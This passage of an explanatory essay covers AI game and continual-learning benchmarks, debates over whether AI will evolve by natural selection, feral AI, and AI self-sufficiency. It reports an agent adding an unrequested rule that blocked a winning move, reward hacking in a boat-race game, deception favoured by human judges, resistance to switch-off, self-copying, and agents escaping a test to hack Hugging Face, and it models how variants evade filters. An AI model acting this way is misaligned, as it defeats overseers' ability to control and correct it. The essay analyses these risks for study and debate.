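The games are also narrower than the real world, since their rules never change and each has a fixed goal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that developers have known the format since March and could train on similar puzzles. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, yet did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.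 Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on this kind of game, though his test cannot show how Anthropic trained the model.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra's compact symbolic notes on how each game worked. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Not all AI systems have this ability. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored only 10% in September.

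### Learning that lasts

Getting better with practice is more useful than solving a new problem once. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents and college students repeatedly play 20 new text games. Some of the hidden rules contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Each agent played a game five or ten times per trial, and 21 to 30 students tried each game.

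| Player | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses. Li and colleagues stress that the top humans beat every agent, which is true of their peak scores. But the top row uses a different winner for each game, drawn from more than 20 players, so it is closer to a team of specialists than to one person. Three of the AI systems had higher peaks than the average of the best five students, and all three had higher average scores than the best student. The strongest agents therefore did better than most students on these games.

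In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, the top three students varied their sequences of actions more than the agents did. After a worse attempt, they set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents more often settled on a strategy that partly worked, but they did better than the students when success required long sequences of steps or exact calculation.

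Memory accounted for most of the difference between agents that improved and agents that did not. Moonshot's model Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points between its early and late attempts when the harness discarded each attempt, and 16.9 points when the harness kept complete records. Agents also need to remember the underlying rule rather than surface details. When Li and colleagues changed the characters, objects or layout of some games but kept the hidden rule, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 points per attempt to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Some weaker agents kept choosing the menu position that had won before, even though the menu had changed.

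*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether AI agents can learn on the job. It has 120 sequences of five assignments, drawn from 89 professional roles, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. In one sequence, an agent reviews bug fixes for a computer chip, then diagnoses a fault, adapts the fixes, checks the chip's security and writes up the defects for customers. The model's weights stay frozen, so the agent can learn only through its harness, the software that runs the model. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences, even with feedback and one chance to revise.

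Those figures are less bad than they look, because one failure ends a sequence and every assignment after it counts as failed. An agent that passed three-quarters of the assignments it reached would pass about 46% of the total and finish 24% of the sequences. An agent must also get every checklist item right to pass an assignment, 27 on average, which a competent professional might sometimes fail to do. Still, the median system gained only 5.3 percentage points from a second try, even after feedback on roughly what went wrong.

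AI systems would learn more deeply from new experience if their weights could change after release. Mint reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried this in 2025. A small model wrote its own training notes and used them to update its weights, and went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%. A known obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned earlier. Richard Sutton, who expects AI to succeed humanity, now runs a company with his former student Khurram Javed that works on continual learning. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent must constantly update its picture of it. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". If he is right, safety tests done before release will be less useful for predicting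 how a system behaves a year later.

### Open worlds and physical ones

Longer and less structured tests put more weight on recovering from setbacks. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour run in Minecraft, a building and survival game with no set path. GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier AI system. Then an explosion destroyed the chest that held its best equipment and the bed that set its restarting point, and for several hours it did almost nothing but grow potatoes. This is one run, in a game that players have documented exhaustively online, so it is weak evidence of how well AI systems discover new rules. But it is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness in February.

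All of these tests take place on a screen. A robot in an unfamiliar house also has to deal with things like a sticking drawer, a glass that is hard to see or a wet floor, and it can't start over after dropping the glass. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to control a robot through unfamiliar commands, trying each one to learn which joints it moves. A person in an unfamiliar kitchen already knows how to move their arms and only has to find things. A fair robot test would therefore use homes and objects absent from training, count damage as well as completed chores, and compare the robot with a first-time human visitor. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that the planning part of this problem is within reach, but hardly any evidence about grip, balance or wear.

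### A test as wide as the human range

People were living in Arctic Siberia more than 30,000 years ago. They had no fur and little bodily resistance to cold, and they survived through sewn clothing, fire, shelter and knowledge of animals. Intelligence alone is a poor substitute for such inherited knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills died at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived. They had tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha ate, but probably did not know how to prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

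A language model starts with a great deal of humanity's cumulative culture, because people wrote it down and developers trained the model on more text than any person has read. But the explorers who died needed local knowledge that nobody had written down for them. In such a place, a machine would also have to learn by watching, asking or experimenting.

An equivalent test for machines could send a group of robots, with a fixed stock of tools and parts, to an Arctic coast, a desert and a rainforest without telling their designers the locations in advance. The robots could use any stored knowledge and share what they learned, but would get no help from engineers and no new supplies. The trial would have to last for years, so that parts wore out and seasons changed. It would test whether the group was still working at the end, and the result would be compared with that of a human group with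 similar equipment and preparation.

Machines already work on Mars, on the deep seabed and inside damaged nuclear reactors, where an unprotected person would die in minutes. But engineers knew the destination in advance, spent years designing for it and usually guided the machine once it arrived, so these successes show the adaptability of people and machines together. An AI population would have to do the designing too before such successes could count as its own adaptability.

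### Copied lessons and copied mistakes

The largest advantage machines have is that a lesson learned by one can be passed to all the others. After James Lind's experiment of 1747 showed that citrus fruit cured scurvy, the Royal Navy took almost 50 years to issue lemon juice routinely. A population of AI systems could have changed every member's behaviour the same day, and it could also change its design in a single generation.

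Copying spreads bad lessons as quickly as good ones. In one of the games that Li and colleagues used, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent built on Opus 5 added a rule to its own instructions against trying many others, including one that would have worked. If every agent in a population copied that rule immediately, none would try the winning combination.

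Identical copies also tend to fail in identical ways. Suppose 1,000 machines meet a new condition and each has a 1% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, about ten fail. If the machines are exact copies in exactly the same situation, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all do. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, so the difference doesn't show up in the average. Over 100 such conditions, the identical population has a 63% chance of at least one total failure. Software can often recover by reverting to an older version, if something is still running to restore it.

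Human groups develop variety without trying, because people copy one another imperfectly and neighbouring groups disagree. AI developers can create it deliberately by keeping several different models in use and trying each update on a few systems before sending it to the rest. However, each separate model needs its own training, and a cautious rollout gives up some of the speed that made copying attractive. Different models may also share blind spots if developers train them on much the same text.

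## Would AI systems evolve by natural selection?

Differences among AI models protect a population against shared faults, and they also give natural selection something to work on. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (*variation*).
2. Offspring tend to resemble their parents (*heredity*).
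3. Some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others (*differential reproduction*).

For natural selection to occur, inherited differences must partly explain why some individuals leave more offspring than others. If a model spreads only because its maker can afford more advertising, selection is not acting on the model's traits. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not require DNA or cells, and researchers have applied them to languages, technologies and ideas.

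### Do current AI models meet the conditions?

AI models vary. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among about 2 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Copying a model's weights normally doesn't change them, so new variants come from people who train models on different data or redesign them, and increasingly from AI systems that do the same work.

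Heredity is clearest in *fine-tuning*, in which a developer takes an existing model and trains it further for a particular job. On Hugging Face, models from the same family resemble one another. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning as a tree, with the original model at the root and one parent for every later model. But developers can merge several models into one, which gives the child several parents. When a leading company trains a new model from scratch, it passes on no weights, though it reuses designs, data and training methods. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts this as heredity too, because he requires only that each generation resemble the one before.

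People decide which models leave descendants. They repeatedly fine-tune popular models, and companies withdraw those that have become too expensive or outdated. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Users deserted Internet Explorer, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's more successful Chrome. However, a popular model does not necessarily have many descendants. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, but copies with frozen weights, like sterile worker ants, pass on nothing.

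AI development therefore meets all three conditions, at least loosely. Car designs and musical genres, both of which Hendrycks lists, also meet them, but nobody expects either to displace humanity. Hendrycks argues that AI is different because AI agents can act for themselves and may one day not need people, whereas a car design cannot act and a political party cannot exist without people.

### Hendrycks's path from competition to selfishness

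Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition pushes firms and armed forces to give work to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and faster. Organisations that refuse lose to those that accept. In his scenario, people check the agents' work carefully at first, but after months without a mistake they drop the checks to save money and start giving broader orders. A firm that once described each advertisement in detail now simply asks for a new campaign. To carry out such orders, an agent may need access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire.

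Different owners also set different limits. One may forbid its agents to break the law, while another only tells them to avoid getting caught. The second owner's agents have more options, so on average they earn more, and competitors copy them. Other traits can spread in the same way. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. A system that daily operations depend on is hard to switch off, so it will outlast one that is easy to remove. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, a generation takes minutes instead of months, and the original designers' intentions have less and less influence.

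Hendrycks calls the traits that win this contest "selfish", by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. By the same definition, an AI system that takes over a clerk's job is often behaving selfishly, even if it doesn't understand what a clerk is. The definition is so broad that it could also cover a spreadsheet. This breadth makes the claim that selection favours selfish AI easier to defend and less alarming, since a system can replace clerks without resisting its owner.

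Natural selection has produced cooperation as well as conflict, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind cooperation would protect people. AI systems would benefit from returning favours only while people had something to offer. Kin selection favours helping a relative when r × b > c, where r is their relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is what the helper loses. Between people and AI, r is roughly zero, while between two copies of one model it is close to one, so kin selection would make AI systems favour each other. Competition between groups would help people only if groups that included them did better than AI-only groups. Hendrycks also doubts that more intelligent systems would automatically be kinder, since reasoning would have to lead them to moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the systems would have to act on them.

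His historical evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could read. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves because these perform better, though nobody fully understands them. This shows that competition can make developers give up transparency, but not that buyers prefer a product that deceives them.

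### A worked example and a formal model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from purely verbal arguments. Evolutionary biology and economics have many mathematical models, so Cowen asked for one with two assumptions. The first was that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. He said he does not look for ruthless employees or research assistants himself. The second was that people can offer AI systems contracts that reward good work, as they do with employees.

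Even a very simple model shows what selection can do. Suppose one variant makes up a share x₀ of a population, and in each cycle it leaves w copies for every copy its rival leaves. After n cycles its share is

xₙ = x₀wⁿ / (x₀wⁿ + 1 − x₀).

A variant that starts at 1% of the population and leaves 5% more copies per cycle than its rivals (w = 1.05) reaches only 1.6% after 10 cycles, which is easy to overlook. Its share is 57% after 100 cycles and 99.4% after 200. Those 200 cycles take nearly 17 years if each lasts a month, but little more than a week if each lasts an hour.

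Now suppose people inspect the population before each round of copying and delete some of the variant's copies.

| Copies of the variant deleted per cycle | Share after 100 cycles | Share after 200 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 99.4% |
| 3% | 6% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.004% | 0.00001% |

A filter that catches less than about 4.8% of the variant's copies per cycle only delays the variant's spread, while one that catches even slightly more eventually eliminates it. The filter has to keep running, though. If people did nothing for 100 cycles and then deleted 99% of the variant's copies once, its share would fall from 57% to 1.3% but return to 57% about 94 cycles later. Deleting every copy would end the problem unless someone produced the variant again.

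The formula applies to any trait, so a variant that people like 5% more would spread just as quickly as one that cheats them. Cowen's question about what people choose to copy therefore matters more than the arithmetic.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AI programs that design their own descendants, while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. The model includes Cowen's assumption about human choice but not his contracts. Because a program can design a descendant very unlike itself, Harris replaces small random mutations with an endlessly branching tree of designs.

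Long-term success in this model depends on what Harris calls the *lineage exponent*, the rate at which a program's line of descendants grows over many generations. Suppose one line alternately multiplies by 4 and by 1, and another multiplies by 2.2 every generation. The first has the higher average multiplier, 2.5 against 2.2, but over two generations it grows by a factor of 4, while the second grows by a factor of 4.84. A program that does very well itself can therefore lose to one that designs better successors.

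Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a program may design descendants worse than itself. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line just like itself. If a program gains fitness from deceiving human judges as well as from its real ability, selection favours both. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of human opinion.

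Objective scores have loopholes too. Hendrycks describes an AI system that earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game. Its boat went round in circles hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race. Harris's programs also cannot communicate or adjust their designs in response to what people do, so his model leaves out the strategic behaviour that worries Hendrycks most.

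### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They use the "Darwinian spaces" of the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each population in an imaginary space whose dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses lie well outside the region occupied by typical wild populations, because they copy themselves but do not vary.

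AI development differs from the typical case in several ways.

| | Typical wild population | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and mixing of genes | Mostly deliberate design |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Often large |
| Inheritance | Mainly from parents | From earlier models, rivals and shared research |
| Selection | Blind | By developers, customers and regulators |

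Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or refusing to breed from them. AI development looks much more like dog breeding than like evolution in the wild. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4, which did not produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

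Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. In such cases the danger comes from what the breeders want, which better regulation or different customers could change.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. In their account, he uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes dog breeding, to argue that AI will evolve, but then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of *blind* selection. Hendrycks had anticipated a similar objection. He argues that competition often leaves the people in charge of AI little real choice but to pick whatever performs best, so most industrial AI development already amounts to natural selection.

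A manager whose firm is about to fail has few options, but what competition forces her to do depends on what customers and governments reward. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the costs helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades.

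AI may be harder to discipline in this way. Boudry and Friederich concede that regulators can list the main ways a reactor fails, whereas general-purpose AI can go wrong in countless ways and its engineers do not fully understand it. An airline's victims are also mostly its customers, who can fly with someone else, but people cheated by a firm's AI agent may never have bought anything from that firm, so their anger does not directly reduce its sales.

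Deception is the hardest case for the domestication view. An AI system that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they say nobody has given a good reason to expect that. Harris's later result provides part of such a reason. In his model, deception can increase simply because human judges reward it, even if the programs have no desires.

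Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AI that escapes human control of its reproduction, or "goes feral". If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied and competed for computing time and money, blind selection would return. After many generations they might well seek dominance and resist being switched off. People could start this process by mistake or on purpose. But the two philosophers think a very intelligent AI population might plan its own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Planning would avoid the waste of evolution, but it would not necessarily make the AI safe for people.

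### The 2026 debate over evolvable AI

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 April 2026. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, defines it as AI whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which a system's spread depends on its success in an open environment.

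Breeder methods are already common. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper's examples include Promptbreeder, which improves instructions for language models by repeatedly varying them and selecting among the results. Another example, AutoML-Zero, started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

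Müller and colleagues draw their evidence about ecosystems from older experiments. In Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, small self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray did not define what counted as success. Some programs became parasites, losing the instructions for copying and using their neighbours' instead. Their hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. A later system, Avida, kept its programs in separate protected areas of memory and rewarded them for solving logic problems. When Avida's hosts and parasites evolved together, more complex abilities repeatedly emerged.

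These experiments show that cheating and parasitism can arise without biology or intelligence. They are weaker evidence about how AI might enter such an ecosystem, because Tierra's programs could copy themselves from the start and lived in a world built for that purpose.

AI could also evolve faster than living things because it can inherit what its predecessors learned. An AI system can store a new skill in its weights or instructions and pass it to every successor, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength he gained from his work. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits *Lamarckian*, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Developers can also move useful changes between models with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, much as bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to one another.

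Boudry and Friederich had argued the opposite, that this kind of sharing mixes family lines and so weakens natural selection. Selection among whole models may weaken while selection among adapters becomes stronger, since a useful adapter can outlive any model that carries it.

Müller and colleagues have two main objections to the comparison with domestic animals. First, farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't help an animal escape, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. Second, imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In the earlier example, suppose a filter deletes 10% of the harmful variant's copies each cycle, but one copy in 10,000 carries a change that hides it from the filter. Hidden copies start as a millionth of the population. The visible copies soon vanish, but the hidden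 ones keep their 5% advantage and grow to just under 2% of the population after 200 cycles and about 70% after 300.

None of this requires superhuman intelligence, so an AI population could become dangerous long before it was superior to people in every way. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, notes that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having a brain.

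The paper's largest claim is that evolvable AI could be a new "major transition" in evolution, a reorganisation of life on the scale of the origin of complex cells. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight of these in nearly four billion years. Müller and colleagues accept, however, that people still maintain AI systems and that current experiments in open-ended evolution mostly take place in closed test environments. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers a different transition, in which people and their AI devices become a single evolving unit.

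Boudry answered in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, a condensed version of his online essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems that Müller and colleagues thought was moving towards an ecosystem. It consists of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and the successful ones produce more descendants. Boudry classes this as breeding, even if the offspring are inventive, because people chose the programming tests that decide which agents succeed.

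He also denies that greater ability makes a machine harder to control. Programmers have been improving chess computers for decades, and the best now play far better than any human without showing any wish to escape. The example shows that skill and ambition are separate. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent with a bank account and internet access has many more ways to cause trouble, whether or not it has ambitions.

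Müller and colleagues had argued that the domestication view assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. Boudry compares this to traditional farming, in which thousands of breeders followed their own preferences. Their animals did not all evolve in one direction, and he sees no reason why AI should. If criminals select AI for fraud, they are still acting as breeders. This is a fair point about the cause, but it does not reduce the harm to victims. Boudry accepts that feral AI may well appear, through accident or malice, and that people might never eradicate it. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of his essay, notes that smallpox is the only infectious human disease people have ever eradicated.

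Boudry finds it reassuring that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. He mentions one exception, early humans, who hunted several large animal species to extinction. They did so with superior intelligence and technology, the same advantage that believers in replacement expect AI to have. Boudry replies that feral AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI on people's side. This defense depends on the well-behaved systems being at least roughly as capable as the feral ones, and on people being able to tell the two apart.

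### The authors' reply and a proposed test

In *Reply to Boudry*, published in PNAS on 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They add that breeding can fail even when people stay in control. Developers cannot fully read a complex system's inner workings, so they can only test how it behaves, and such tests are bad at finding rare disasters. If 3,000 tests turn up no failures, the true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000. A system used a million times a day could then fail 1,000 times daily.

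Müller and colleagues also cite two recent studies in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by breaking into other computers. They say that this behaviour did not evolve, but they think it could open the way to uncontrolled evolution. In the original paper they had said that no known agent was capable of *full* self-replication. That can still be true, because the studies concern software spreading to machines that people had already built. Whether AI could reproduce the machines is a separate question.

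In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that too much caution can also kill people, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. He accepts that developers may have to select AI by its behaviour without understanding how it works inside, but says farmers did the same for thousands of years. He is firmer about deception, and calls a language model's behaviour only an imitation of it. A moth with false eyes on its wings belongs to a lineage that survived because the trick worked, whereas a language model's future copies, once it is in use, do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

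This argument is more convincing for a single model than for a series of them. If a company builds its next model from whichever version human judges preferred, and the judges preferred some versions because they were misleading, the misleading versions leave more descendants. Boudry anticipates this objection and replies that AI companies retrain models when they find deception, but that doesn't address the deception they miss.

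In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test and hacked into Hugging Face. A reader commenting on the essay took this as proof that the line between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incident shows that AI can escape containment without thousands of generations of selection. But to go feral in the biological sense, escaped systems would have to keep reproducing, and their descendants would have to inherit differences that affected their success.

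Since much of the argument is about where breeding ends and an ecosystem begins, it would help to have a test. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published on 10 July, propose checking every AI system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or weights persist in later versions.
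- It has some means of producing variation, such as rewriting its code or merging with other models.
- Something rewards certain variants over others, for example test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world through browsers, rented computers, robots or institutions.

Even a brilliant chatbot would fail most of these checks if it had frozen weights and no tools, while a mediocre agent that could rent servers, modify itself and pass on the changes might meet all five. Rana and Singh want developers to record each system's ancestry and to release only agents that cannot acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision. Their thresholds are mostly yes-or-no rules, so regulators would still have to decide how much human help copying can involve and still count as "autonomous".

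The two sides disagree less about policy than about theory. Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Boudry doubts that today's systems are near a Darwinian threshold, but he also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Both policies face the problem described in the antibiotic comparison, because a control that works 99% of the time selects for the systems that escape it.

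### The environment that does the selecting

In the argument that AI will replace humanity, evolution explains how harmful traits could spread even if nobody wants them. But selection would not make AI fitter in general, because it adapts a population to a particular environment, which for AI is currently a market. Customers reward systems that are cheap, useful and pleasant to deal with, and very few pay for a system's ability to survive without customers.

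*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic species return to the wild, describes how domestication changes animals and plants in ways that make them less able to thrive in nature. Yet some have gone feral and spread widely. An escaped pig has an advantage over AI because it can already feed itself and have piglets.

An escaped AI system would run on computers that people power and repair. Selection would favour systems that were good at stealing computing time and avoiding notice, which could make them a serious and lasting nuisance, but it would not favour killing the people who kept the electricity on. Companies could unintentionally change these selection pressures. They have good reasons to buy robots that run power stations, mend cooling systems and build other robots, and if they keep choosing the ones that need the least human help, they will be selecting for independence.

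## Could an AI population maintain and reproduce itself without people?

If companies' preference for independent robots went far enough, the result could be *self-sufficient AI*, an AI population able to keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Ajeya Cotra of METR described this milestone in early 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She prefers it to "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that some people already apply it to existing systems.

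The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI system may be able to run a power station, but if people still do the work there and no robots are on site, the AI population is not self-sufficient. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do the work, because automation would make production faster and cheaper. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the few people still working are.

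### From quartz to robots

An AI system's supply chain starts in mines, which provide high-purity quartz, copper, aluminium and many other materials. Furnaces and chemical plants turn quartz into extremely pure silicon, which machines grow into large crystals and slice into thin discs called wafers. A chip factory, or *fab*, coats each wafer with a light-sensitive layer, and a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern and add material, and the cycle repeats many times before the wafer holds working chips.

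The finished chips go into data centres, which depend on power stations and a grid. All of this equipment wears out, so the AI population also needs robots to inspect, repair and replace it. The robots need motors, gears, batteries, sensors and chips. Since the fabs that make those chips also need robots to keep running, a gap anywhere in the chain would eventually stop the whole system.

An AI population could at first grow by making its programs more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects these efficiency gains to run out, after which more copies would need more chips, buildings and power. Over longer periods, the population would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from its industry, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

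### Losing people too early

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI population that lost its human suppliers before it could replace them would destroy itself. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years. Only a few companies, in different parts of the world, carry out each step in making them, and much of the knowledge is unwritten and passes between engineers through apprenticeship. People also run the power grid, which would probably fail without them long before the chips wore out.

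AI Impacts argues that even a very intelligent system, which might be able to work out how to do all these jobs, could not be sure of succeeding without practice. Robots with excellent hands would still need it, just as most people have hands that could do almost any manual job but still have to learn the job. Practice would also be conspicuous, because it is much easier to notice that an AI system is making semiconductors than to find out whether it is hiding its aims.

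An AI population with long-term goals would have a strong reason to keep people alive for as long as it depended on them. That reason would not protect people from a system that lacks long-term goals or overestimates its own abilities, and it would disappear once machines could run the whole supply chain. One reader commented that the article overstates the difficulties by overlooking obvious partial solutions. A stock of unused chips, for example, would give the machines more time, but they would still have to learn to make chips before the stock ran out.

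### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

People have long doubted that a machine could copy itself, even in principle. One objection was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as when an assembly line builds cars. Another was that a self-copying machine would have to contain a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

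The mathematician John von Neumann showed that neither objection holds. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes his solution. Von Neumann imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with a tape of instructions. The machine picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones in the order given on the tape. When it has built a second machine, it copies its tape onto the blank tape inside the new one and switches the new machine on. The machine uses its tape both as instructions to follow and as a pattern to copy, much as living things use DNA. This removes the endless regress, because the tape never has to describe itself.

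Von Neumann later worked out a version he could analyse mathematically, on a grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He proved that a pattern on such a grid can build a copy of itself.

The machine in the sea of parts uses parts that somebody else has made. A real population would have to make its own parts, the machines that make them, and the parts for those machines. *Closure* is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing system can make for itself. A system with full closure could still take in sunlight and rock, but it would need nothing that outsiders had made, and no outsiders to control it.

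Freitas and Gilbreath give a condition for the list of parts to end. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, tools that add half a new kind to the list. The tools add 500 kinds, the tools to make those add 250, and the total approaches 2,000. If the average is 0.9, the total is 10,000. If the average is one or more, the list never ends and full closure is impossible. The human economy shows that the list can end, since people and machines together make every kind of machine in use. But Freitas and Gilbreath did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, and nobody has built one since.

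### NASA's lunar factory and the last few percent

The NASA study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Robots would spend a year unpacking it and paving the site by melting lunar soil with focused sunlight. Other robots would then dig up soil for a chemical plant, which would extract the elements the factory needed. Fabrication and assembly machines would turn these into new equipment. A roof of solar cells would supply the power. After the first year, the factory would make 100 tons of its own machinery annually.

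The study calculated that after 18 years of growth such factories could produce about 4 billion tons a year, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time. This assumes that all existing factories work together on each new one without interfering with one another. If each factory instead built one copy of itself a year, the study's figures imply an output of about 13 million tons a year, roughly 1/300 as much. In a shorter account of the project, Freitas and Zachary (1981) call the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude estimates.

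Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had suggested that 90 to 96% closure was possible, but for factories that made other products, not copies of themselves. The remaining 4 to 10%, which included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, came to be called "vitamin parts" because a factory needed them only in small amounts but could not work without them. A lunar factory could import these parts from Earth because they are light. An AI population without people would have no such supplier, and chips are among the parts it would need most.

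A growing population with only partial closure also still depends on outside suppliers. If 1,024 lunar factories each built a 100-ton copy of itself in a year at 95% closure, together they would need 5,120 tons of parts from outside, compared with five tons for the first factory.

The last few percent of closure require the most raw material. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain all the elements in its own machinery. With the 84 elements in their estimate for US industry, full closure would take nearly 3,000 tons of soil for every ton of machinery. A design with only 18 elements would need 45 tons. In both cases, 14 tons or less would be enough for 90% closure. Machines designed for independence might therefore look very different from today's, with heavier motors or slower chips made from more common materials.

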